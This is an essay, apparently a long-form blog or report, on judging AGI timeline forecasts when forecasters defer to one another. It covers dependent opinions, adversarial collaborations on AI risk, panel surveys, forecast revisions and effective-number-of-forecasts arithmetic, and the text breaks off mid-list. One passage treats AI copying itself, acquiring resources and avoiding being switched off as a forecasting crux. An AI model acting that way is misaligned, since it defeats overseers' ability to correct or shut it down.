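Suppose you think there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2035. You then learn that a respected forecaster expects it by then, and you judge that she would be three times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. Your estimate should rise to 67%. Next you hear that one of her readers agrees.

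- If the reader accepts her claims 95% of the time whether they are right or wrong, the second bracket is 95 ÷ 95 = 1, and your estimate stays at 67%.
- If he accepts them 95% of the time when they are right but only 50% of the time when they are wrong, it is 95 ÷ 50 = 1.9, and your estimate rises to 79%.

A follower's agreement can be useless as evidence even if the follower doesn't accept everything the forecaster says. A reader who accepted 40% of her true claims and 40% of her false ones would also have a ratio of 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

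He describes two ways a follower can do better. One is to reach the belief without relying on the leader, as when two people witness the same event or run separate experiments. The other is to listen to the leader's reasons, look for objections the leader never considered, and agree only after finding that those objections fail. Someone who has only learned the leader's reasons has done neither, even if they can repeat them perfectly.

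In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) objects that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain the objection with a weather forecast in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate. Sensible people who rely on a particular meteorologist may know little about the weather but be good at judging meteorologists. Learning that they trust her can therefore be a reason to trust her more, even if they repeat everything she says about the weather.

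Barnett's test is whether you could have predicted the agreement. If you didn't know what these people thought of the meteorologist, you learn from their agreement that they judged her reliable. If you already knew that, you could have predicted that they would repeat today's forecast, and hearing them do so adds nothing. Similarly, if you have never heard of Cotra, learning that ten sensible researchers rely on her is a reason to take her forecast more seriously, but if you already know how highly they regard her, you learn nothing more from their dates. And if nine of them trust her because the tenth does, their shared opinion of her is mostly one person's judgment.

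The same test applies to people who combine others' forecasts. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn asks three reliable friends for the answer to a logic problem and adopts the most common answer. She may well be right more often than any of them, but someone who already knows all three answers learns nothing from hers. Likewise, a careful average of published timelines may be the best forecast available to a newcomer but add nothing for a reader who has seen the forecasts it combines.

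### Lackey's defence of dependent believers

In 2013 the philosopher Jennifer Lackey challenged the idea that a completely dependent opinion adds nothing. Barnett sets out Lackey's argument using a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, while Beth and Chad both give another, and Chad got his from Beth. In the example, all three are peers, with the same evidence and equal ability. The question is whether Chad's answer adds anything to Beth's.

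Lackey's reply depends on how Chad used Beth's answer. He may have relied on her "autonomously", by assessing how reliable she is, watching for signs of error and comparing her answer with what he already believed. His agreement then counts, because a checked answer is more likely to be right than an unchecked one. If he just parroted her, his answer is worthless, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality. Someone who would copy Beth however unreliable she was isn't her peer. Lackey concludes that neither case requires a rule against counting dependent opinions.

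Barnett accepts that checking matters but thinks the rule is still necessary. If Chad always copies Beth, he is right exactly as often as she is, so they are peers in accuracy. His answer still adds no evidence to hers, and the reason must be that it depends on hers. In the chicken example, everybody sensibly uses a good method, yet their millions of opinions still count as one.

He also thinks that critical assessment counts only if it could have led to disagreement. If Chad double-checks every answer he copies but never changes one, his answers are no more informative than if he hadn't checked. If Beth persuades Chad with an argument, how much his agreement adds depends on how likely he was to accept a good argument from her and how likely he was to accept a bad one. If she is so charismatic that he would have accepted either, his agreement adds very little.

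Lackey's and Goldman's views are therefore closer than they first appear, since both give credit to a follower who assesses the source critically. But Goldman also requires the assessment to be effective at catching mistakes. Lackey describes an autonomous believer by what the person does, and someone can do all of it conscientiously without ever noticing a mistake.

### Checking a model without building one

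Most people who examine timeline models closely don't build their own. Barnett's exam suggests how much their agreement with a model could raise confidence in it. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, so her answer alone deserves 83% confidence. If Chad is equally reliable, solves the problem separately and gets the same answer, confidence should rise to 96%. If he instead checks Beth's work, and his checks catch half of her mistakes and never reject a correct answer, his approval raises confidence to 91%.

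A checker who caught 80% of Beth's mistakes would be as useful as a second person solving the problem, and a better checker would be more useful. So a forecaster who has never built a model may be as good a source of evidence as one who has. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) likewise reports that dependent sources can be more informative than independent ones, and that people generally don't realise this.

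Finnur Dellsén published a proof that appears to show that agreement among more independent experts is always more reliable, other things being equal. Wright found that the proof assumes that experts who depend on one another agree more often only when they are wrong. But if Jill explains to Iris why an alternative hypothesis fails, the two may also agree more often on the truth. Iris remains autonomous as long as she assesses Jill's reasoning herself. We have to know how the group reasons to tell whether such influence is harmful.

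Most reviewers of AI 2027 seem never to have looked at its timelines model, so they would have raised no objection to it whether it was right or wrong. Their silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning it is almost no evidence either way. If titotal, who read the code closely enough to find a bug, had approved of the model instead, that one approval would have been better evidence for the forecast than the silence of all those reviewers.

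Checkers can still miss errors outside the part they examine. Confirming that the code matches the write-up, for example, doesn't test whether progress will follow the assumed curve. Wright argues that groups accept fewer errors when their members can criticise a claim from different points of view, so a model benefits more from review by an economist, a chip engineer and a statistician than by three people who build similar models. Timeline forecasts also won't be compared with outcomes for years, so nobody knows what share of the mistakes any given checker catches.

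### Evidence that separates the cases better

When two doctors give the same diagnosis, they may have used the same test results, had similar training or talked to each other. Pilditch and colleagues point out that all three can produce the same pattern of agreement. To distinguish these causes, one has to find cases where they would lead to different results. For forecasters, that usually means finding out what they thought before they encountered a shared source, or where they disagree with it.

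Dated notes are the simplest evidence of this kind. Suppose 20% of independent forecasters can produce a note that gives roughly their present forecast and was written before the source they most resemble appeared, and 1% of deferrers can too, because they happened to have a similar forecast already. If 30% of people are independent, finding such a note raises the chance that someone is independent to 90%, while finding none lowers it only to 26%. With these illustrative numbers, the asymmetry is the opposite of the one for explanations, which are more useful for detecting deference than for ruling it out, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

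A written record of a forecast rules out only the sources that came after it. A forecast written down in 2019 can't have come from Cotra's 2020 report, but it might have come from an earlier forecaster. People who have written down many forecasts over the years may also remember only the one that looks best now, so the whole series is better evidence than a single record.

Reasoning is harder to match by luck than a date. If someone wrote in 2024 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months, they had the main idea of METR's 2025 paper before METR published it. Independently arriving at the year 2030 would be much less remarkable, because there are a limited number of years to choose from.

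For forecasts made after the source appeared, disagreement about particular inputs is more useful evidence of independence than a general claim to have thought it through. Kokotajlo published both his own estimate of uplift's doubling time and the longer one he used out of deference, so readers can see which part of the forecast is his. Benson-Tilsen and Aird both recommend sharing both kinds of estimate.

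Changing an input is weak evidence of independence if the change hardly affects the date. If a forecaster changes several inputs and always arrives back at the source's date, they may have chosen the changes to fit. Disagreement about one input is not evidence of independence about the others. Jurkovic and Lifland, for example, chose very different thresholds for a superhuman coder but used the same curve. Barnett notes that dependence is a property of particular opinions, not of people, and a forecaster can be independent about the threshold while deferring about the trend.

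Researchers could also measure Goldman's condition directly by randomly giving forecasters either a sound version of a simple timelines model or one with a serious mistake, then asking whether they accept the result. They could use the original AI 2027 code with forecasters who haven't read titotal's critique. If forecasters accepted the sound model 95% of the time and the faulty one 50% of the time, their agreement would have the ratio of 1.9 from the earlier example, at least for mistakes of that kind. If they accepted both equally often, their agreement would add no evidence, however well they could explain the model.

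## Observing how people change their forecasts

People often reveal more about where a forecast came from when they change it than when they defend it. They might change it because of a new argument, an event such as the release of a surprisingly capable AI model, or changes in other people's forecasts. Only the last is deference, but forecasts may also move together because thousands of people react to the same argument or event.

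To tell these cases apart, an observer needs the old and new forecasts, the date of the change and the reason the person gave at the time. The most detailed records of this kind are about AI risk, not timelines.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Risk Analysis*, December 2025) describes the project. It was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

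Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were subject experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. The search for this group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over the eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side.

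| Estimated risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' estimates barely changed, and their median and mean moved in opposite directions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but events probably did more than the debate to lower the group's median. Nobody could have known this from the medians alone. Three of the six said they had changed their minds because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of it. The sixth gave no reason. These are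 people's own accounts, though, and they may be more willing to say that the news changed their minds than that an opponent did.

Poor understanding of the other side doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants named much the same arguments for low risk as the sceptics did: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics did about as well at naming the arguments for high risk. This test was easier than Caplan's because the researchers compared the lists, and no judge had to spot an impostor. Some participants still felt that the other side had misunderstood them.

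Opponents in other fields don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether an adversarial collaboration had changed their own or their adversary's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### Whose change of mind would matter

The participants also had to say what would change their minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before the end of 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how they would judge the risk if the event happened.

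The crux that most narrowed the gap between the two sides was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The median sceptic said this finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and would still put the risk at 25% if it happened and at about 23% if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

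Of the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster from an earlier tournament gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 17% |
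| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | Sceptics | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row need not come from the same person.)

Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations. One is "normative influence", in which people defer to their social or intellectual peers. The other, which they think is more likely, is "informational influence", in which people change their forecasts because others whose reasoning they trust have changed their minds, and so have probably learned something surprising. The study could not separate the two.

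Even if the second explanation is correct, it is unclear whether the participants were deferring. A sceptic might trust the superforecasters' judgement that the evidence had changed, which would be deference. Or the sceptic might expect to see the same evidence and be convinced by it directly, treating the superforecasters' change of mind only as a sign of how the world would have changed by then. A further question could distinguish these cases: "Suppose the superforecasters have raised their estimate to 5%, and you have seen everything they have seen and were not convinced. What would your estimate be?" Anyone who would still change their estimate substantially is giving weight to the superforecasters' opinion itself.

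Nine of the sceptics in the table were themselves superforecasters, so when they predicted what they would believe if superforecasters changed their minds, they were partly predicting their own behaviour. The median sceptic would ignore the alignment researchers, but the question was about those researchers becoming less worried, and someone who already puts the risk at 0.1% has little room to lower their estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that each side trusts authorities similar to itself much more than the other side's. That is probably right, but a question about alignment researchers becoming more worried would have tested the sceptics more fairly.

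### Persuasion in the 2022 tournament

The collaboration followed an earlier attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts worked in teams and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The median expert on AI gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, against 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*), although the participants had exchanged millions of words (Karger, 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*).

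Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the forecasters had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when nobody can check a forecast for decades. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These people also overestimated how worried others were, and people who think their colleagues already agree with them have less reason to reconsider.

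Readers of the first results had a simpler explanation, that the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough and few of them could make a good case for AI risk. The 2023 project was partly a test of this explanation, and its result counts against it. Neither study shows which side was right to keep its view, though the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters in the tournament, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress over the next few years.

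Because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. The superforecasters did this better than the experts, but Hadshar, who wrote up the AI risk results with the institute, explains that their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their advantage may reflect familiarity rather than better judgement. Being able to predict their colleagues' forecasts also means they could have adjusted their own towards them without asking anyone.

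### One evening at Harvard

In March 2026, a much shorter event seemed to have a much larger effect. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

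That figure makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
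|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so their average is not worth much.)

Prior familiarity with the subject had no significant correlation with the estimates people gave before the talk, but afterwards the people who knew least tended to give the highest estimates. If newcomers moved most because the others had already taken the arguments into account, the others should have arrived more worried than the newcomers, and they didn't. Perhaps the effect of such a talk wears off, or newcomers who choose to attend one are unusually worried to begin with. Nobody surveyed the audience again later, so we can't tell.

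Self-selection certainly affected the starting point. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, their median answer was 5%, a tenth of this audience's estimate before the talk. Some of that gap may also be because Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and fewer than half completed both surveys. People the talk annoyed may have been less willing to fill in the second one.

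Social pressure is harder to measure. People answered the same question twice within a couple of hours. In between, they heard an hour of argument for one conclusion, and they could easily guess which way the speaker hoped they would move. The survey was anonymous, which helps, but there was no comparison group that heard a different talk. Soares gave the talk and was one of the two people who analysed the results.

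Even if every change was sincere, the study can't show whether the arguments or the speaker persuaded people. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, more than any other group's, which may be because they understood something new or because the speaker impressed them. Researchers could test this by giving some of the audience the same arguments without the speaker's name and credentials, then surveying everyone again a month later. Opinions hardly changed in Field's reading experiment, but that experiment involved AI experts and a weaker form of persuasion.

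### What carries over to timelines

None of these percentages apply to timelines. People who disagree about AI risk may agree about when powerful AI will arrive, as the 2023 participants largely did. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed much more about what would come next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

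Timeline disputes should also have better cruxes. In its summary of the 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute says that when people disagree a lot, there is probably no single question that would bring them much closer, because if there were, they would already disagree less. But the full report gives a hypothetical exception, in which two people put the risk at 1% and 40% but agree on what it would be if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and on what it would be otherwise. They disagree almost entirely about whether that growth will happen, which they will know by 2030.

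One person might expect AGI in 2030 and another in 2050, though both would say 2030 if AI could manage month-long software projects by the end of 2027. They can keep their dates until then. If the result goes against one of them and that person doesn't change their date, the stated crux was not the real reason for the forecast.

The Harvard result suggests, more tentatively, that someone's first serious encounter with the subject can greatly change their forecast. If so, the best time to ask people for their independent impression of timelines is before that encounter.

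### A panel that answers twice

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the best repeated survey of opinion about AI progress, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on forecaster Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

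Between the two surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute compared the answers of the same 264 people, so the rise can't be due to a change in who was on the panel. About 15% of the participants moved up by more than one level, 11% moved down by more than one, and the rest stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

The average rose only slightly because many larger changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. If the panellists had all been following the same few people, there should have been fewer big falls. Some of the changes may just be noise, since few people remember an answer they gave nine months earlier. But the panellists do not all repeat a single consensus, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also reports that about half of the total variation in their forecasts, across all questions, came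 from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The repeated question was about AI's impact, not when AGI will arrive. Only the spring 2026 wave has a result for AGI timing, with a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. A later wave could show how those dates change, but only if it uses the same definition of AGI. The institute's article defines AGI by comparison with a 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote describes AI that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work. Comparing waves therefore requires knowing which definition the panellists saw.

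Answers to LEAP questions about what the panellists will think can also be mistaken for the panellists' own forecasts of AI progress. In the first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of that year. It first reported the answers as the experts' own probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. In fact, the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid". The institute corrected the wording after criticism from titotal and other readers, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*.

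The two statements can mean quite different things. Imagine that Nora gives a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. On average she expects

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%.

Omar gives rapid progress only a 10% chance, but he has less faith in the panel. He expects 60% to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't:

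0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%.

Nora and Omar give the same answer, although Nora thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as Omar does. Omar's answer could also rise next year only because he has changed his mind about his colleagues.

The institute can score predictions of the panel's answer by counting votes, whereas nobody can say objectively whether progress was "rapid". To learn what panellists themselves believe as well, it could ask them two questions, one about the world and one about the panel. Asking both would be especially useful for studying deference. If panellists' own forecasts tended to move towards their earlier predictions of the panel's answer, that would be a sign that they were following each other.

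### Named forecasters change direction together

Several well-known forecasters have published AGI dates more than once. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025, most of those who revised their dates moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Jurkovic and Amodei, but Todd chose an earlier date. The combined forecast on Metaculus also moved later that year. Between January and April 2026, all the forecasters who revised their dates moved them earlier. These comparisons are rough because people define AGI differently and some changed their definitions between forecasts.

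Whether the AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved earlier or later can depend on which previous forecast they are compared with. In December 2025, its new model gave May 2031 as a representative date for an automated coder and July 2034 for AI far beyond human intelligence. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese trade-press article, put the delay relative to the older model at about four years and attributed it to physical limits such as electricity, data centres and chips. In February 2026 the forecasters judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in AI 2027, and moved their likely date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer. By the end of March, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their medians for an automated coder more than a year earlier than their forecasts of a few months before, though the new medians were still later than the AI 2027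 scenario.

Some of the delay in 2025 came from improvements to the forecasters' models, including corrections that followed titotal's critique, rather than from events. The forecasters made these changes in response to argument, and the changes were larger than any the adversarial collaboration produced in forecasts of risk. It may be easier to persuade forecasters that a calculation contains a mistake than that their whole way of thinking about the future is wrong.

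When forecasters move closer together, they may be reacting to the same news or to each other. For example, at the start of 2026, Petra might expect AGI in 2030 and Quentin might expect it in 2040. News that cuts a fifth off the remaining time would move Petra's forecast to early 2029 and Quentin's to early 2037. If there is no news but each of them moves a tenth of the way towards the other's date, their forecasts become 2031 and 2039. The gap shrinks from ten years to eight in both cases, so convergence alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The direction of the changes does, because the news makes both dates earlier, while mutual influence makes Petra's later.

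If forecasters only averaged each other's dates, the one with the earliest date would never move to an earlier one. Kokotajlo already had one of the earliest dates among independent forecasters when he shortened his timeline in early 2026, so influence within that group can't explain the change. METR's new measurements contributed to it, and his slight deference to researchers at AI companies may have too. Fast progress also surprised most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison, and it would have led people to forecast earlier dates whether or not they talked to each other.

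Common news therefore probably explains the direction in which forecasts moved in 2026. Influence may still have made some changes bigger, or led people to revise their forecasts without looking at the news themselves. Checking this would require the exact date of every revision, since dates to the nearest few months are too coarse. If most forecasters moved within days of a METR release, they were probably responding to the news. A wave of revisions after one famous forecaster's announcement would suggest influence, but someone who takes a month to study a new measurement may publish after the famous forecaster without having followed them.

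### The revisions of late 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates hardly changed in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes them as slightly sooner and says the forecasters had become somewhat more confident because of their new methods.

The next change was much bigger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. It also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027.

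The milestone they discuss is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human ones without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. By November all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

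The update was clearly a response to news, which Lifland and colleagues state plainly. But the six people who signed it did not bring their dates forward independently, because they work together and were all reacting to one organisation's estimate of progress at one company. If the true figure is closer to 1.3 than to two, all six forecasts are probably too early for the same reason. Other forecasters who revise their dates because of the same estimate will share that error, even if they have never read the update.

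### Changes that a forecaster can see coming

A rational forecaster's probability for an event today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A forecaster who expects to become more or less confident on average should change their forecast now.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example with numbers typical of a good crux. A concerned participant puts the risk from AI at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen by 2030. If it happens, the estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%:

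0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

This person will probably become more worried, which is rational because the likely rise is small and the unlikely fall is large. The same rule limits how often big changes can happen. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because the average of their possible later estimates would then be more than 0.1%.

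In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about people who change their views in a direction they could have predicted, which a fully rational forecaster wouldn't do. He had long expected AI to improve, but seeing new models made the danger feel more real to him. He advises imagining the AI systems you already expect to see, asking how worried you would be then, and taking that into account today.

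If you give a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 but are sure you will say 50% after seeing next year's models, you should already be at 50%. This doesn't apply if you expect to change your mind for bad reasons. Someone about to join a company where everyone expects AGI by 2030 may correctly predict that they will soon expect it too. If they think this will happen because they want to fit in, they have no reason to change their forecast now, but they have good reason to write it down.

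The rule applies to probabilities, not to the median dates people usually quote, so a median date that keeps moving later doesn't prove bad forecasting. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a constant 5% chance of AGI in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. Their median is about 13 and a half years away, and it will still be that far away after a year without AGI. They therefore know in advance that there is a 95% chance their median date will be a year later next year. Their probability of AGI within the original ten years does follow the rule. It starts at 40%, and in a year's time it will be 37% if AGI hasn't arrived and 100% if it has. Weighted by their likelihood, those two outcomes average 40%.

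### Comparing movement with uncertainty

People should, on average, become more certain as they learn. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, turns this idea into a statistical test. A forecaster who keeps making big changes without becoming more certain is probably overreacting, and one who becomes very certain through tiny steps is probably underreacting.

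If p is the probability that someone gives to an event, the test compares two quantities:

- movement: the sum of the squared changes in p
- fall in uncertainty: p(1 − p) at the start, minus p(1 − p) at the end.

p(1 − p) is highest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and is zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster whose starting probability was sound, the squared change in p equals the fall in p(1 − p) on average. This follows from the rule about predictable changes. If the average of the new probabilities equals the old one, the average squared change is the average of the new p² minus the old p², which is also the average fall in p(1 − p).

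For example, a forecaster might give a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 and expect the next year's news either to raise this to 60% or to lower it to 20%, with equal probability. The movement, which is the squared change in the forecast, will be 0.2² = 0.04 in both cases. Uncertainty starts at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It will be 0.24 if the forecast rises to 60% and 0.16 if it falls to 20%, an average of 0.20, so the expected fall in uncertainty is also 0.04.

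The table shows how three forecasters who start at 40% might do over a longer period.

| Successive probabilities of AGI by 2035 | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Possible interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 60%, 40%, 60%, 40% | 0.16 | 0 | Overreacts to each headline, or to whoever spoke last |
| 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 0.05 | 0.15 | Reacts too little each time and has to keep catching up |
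| 40%, 60%, 80% | 0.08 | 0.08 | No sign of either problem |

The test is useful for timelines because it can be applied to the forecasts alone, without knowing when AGI will arrive. But the two quantities only have to match on average over many forecasts, so any of these three people could have been rational and had an unusual run of news. The test also requires repeated probabilities for the same event, while AI forecasters tend to publish medians for milestones that change from year to year. Kokotajlo, for example, has published forecasts for AGI, a superhuman coder, an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher.

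Adding more forecasters helps less than it seems to, because people who followed the news in 2026 saw much the same surprises in the same order. A hundred of their records are closer to one independent sample than to a hundred. If AI advanced faster than nearly everyone had reason to expect, many sensible forecasters would have moved steadily in one direction and appeared to be underreacting. Random changes, such as going from 40% one month to 45% the next for no reason, make forecasters look more like they are overreacting, because their forecasts move without any new information.

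Passing the test also doesn't show that the forecaster worked alone, because someone who copies every revision a rational forecaster makes will pass whenever that forecaster does.

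## Counting the independent opinions behind a set of forecasts

If 20 people give dates for AGI and we know how correlated their errors are, we can calculate how many independent forecasters would be equally informative. This effective number of forecasts is often far smaller than the number of people, but nobody has measured the correlation needed to calculate it for AI timelines.

### The effective number of forecasts

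A forecaster's error is the gap between their date and the true one. Suppose that n forecasters are unbiased, that each error has the same variance σ², and that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². To get the variance of the average, divide by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = (σ² ÷ n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

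The average of m independent forecasts has a variance of σ² ÷ m. The two averages are equally precise when

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. If the correlation between forecast errors is ρ = 0.2, 20 forecasts are as informative as 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 4.2, independent forecasts. With ρ = 0.5, the number falls to about 1.9.

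| Number of forecasts | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Upper limit (1 ÷ ρ) | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The limit exists because averaging removes only the errors that forecasters don't share. In this model, ρ is the fraction of the error variance that forecasters share. If each forecast's error has a standard deviation of 10 years and ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation of the average's error is about 7.2 years with 20 forecasts and about 7.1 with a million. If the errors were independent, it would be about 2.2 years with 20 forecasts.

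Real forecasters come in groups. If 20 people all belong to one group with ρ = 0.8, they are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Now split them into two groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.8 inside each group and 0.2 between people in different groups. Each group's average has a variance of 0.82σ², and the average of the two groups has a variance of

(0.82σ² + 0.2σ²) ÷ 2 = 0.51σ²,

so the 20 people are now worth about 2.0. Adding ten more members to the single group would have left it at 1.2.

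One outsider can help a lot, but only if the reader gives that person enough weight. Suppose a newcomer joins the group of 20, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2 with everyone else's. In a plain average of all 21 dates, the newcomer has less than 5% of the weight, and the effective number rises only from 1.2 to 1.3. If the newcomer gets 43% of the weight, the best choice here, it rises to 1.8. Adding a new line of evidence therefore helps more than adding people who rely on an old one, but a simple average loses most of the benefit.

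### Forecasters who talk before they answer

Conversation can also reduce the effective number of independent opinions, even if everyone starts out with independent errors. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) analyses what happens when experts average their forecasts with those of the people they know and a decision-maker then averages the results. The worst case among sparsely connected groups is a star, in which everyone else talks only to one central person.

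Each outer member reports a date halfway between their own and the central person's. In a large group, the members' own errors cancel out, but half of the central person's error remains. Halving an error quarters its variance, so the group's average is about as accurate as the average of four independent forecasts. The average is most accurate with 15 members and gets slightly worse as more join.

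This model covers a single round of conversation and leaves out the longer chains of indirect deference described earlier. Having several centres helps a lot, because a crowd split into equally large stars has an effective number of about four times the number of centres. Ten well-known forecasters with separate followings could therefore support about 40 independent opinions, assuming that the ten don't influence each other and that everyone's initial errors are uncorrelated. If everyone talks to the same number of people, conversation doesn't reduce the effective number in this model.

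### How a crowd can settle on the wrong answer

In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that a large crowd can be wrong even when everyone in it is rational and has their own evidence. For example, people might take turns saying whether AGI will arrive by 2035, with yes and no equally likely at the start. Each person has private evidence that points to the right answer two-thirds of the time, and hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

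1. Hana goes first and has only her own evidence. If it points to yes, she says yes, and everyone can tell what she found.
2. If Igor's evidence also points to yes, he says yes. If it points to no, the evidence is balanced, and he follows his own and says no.
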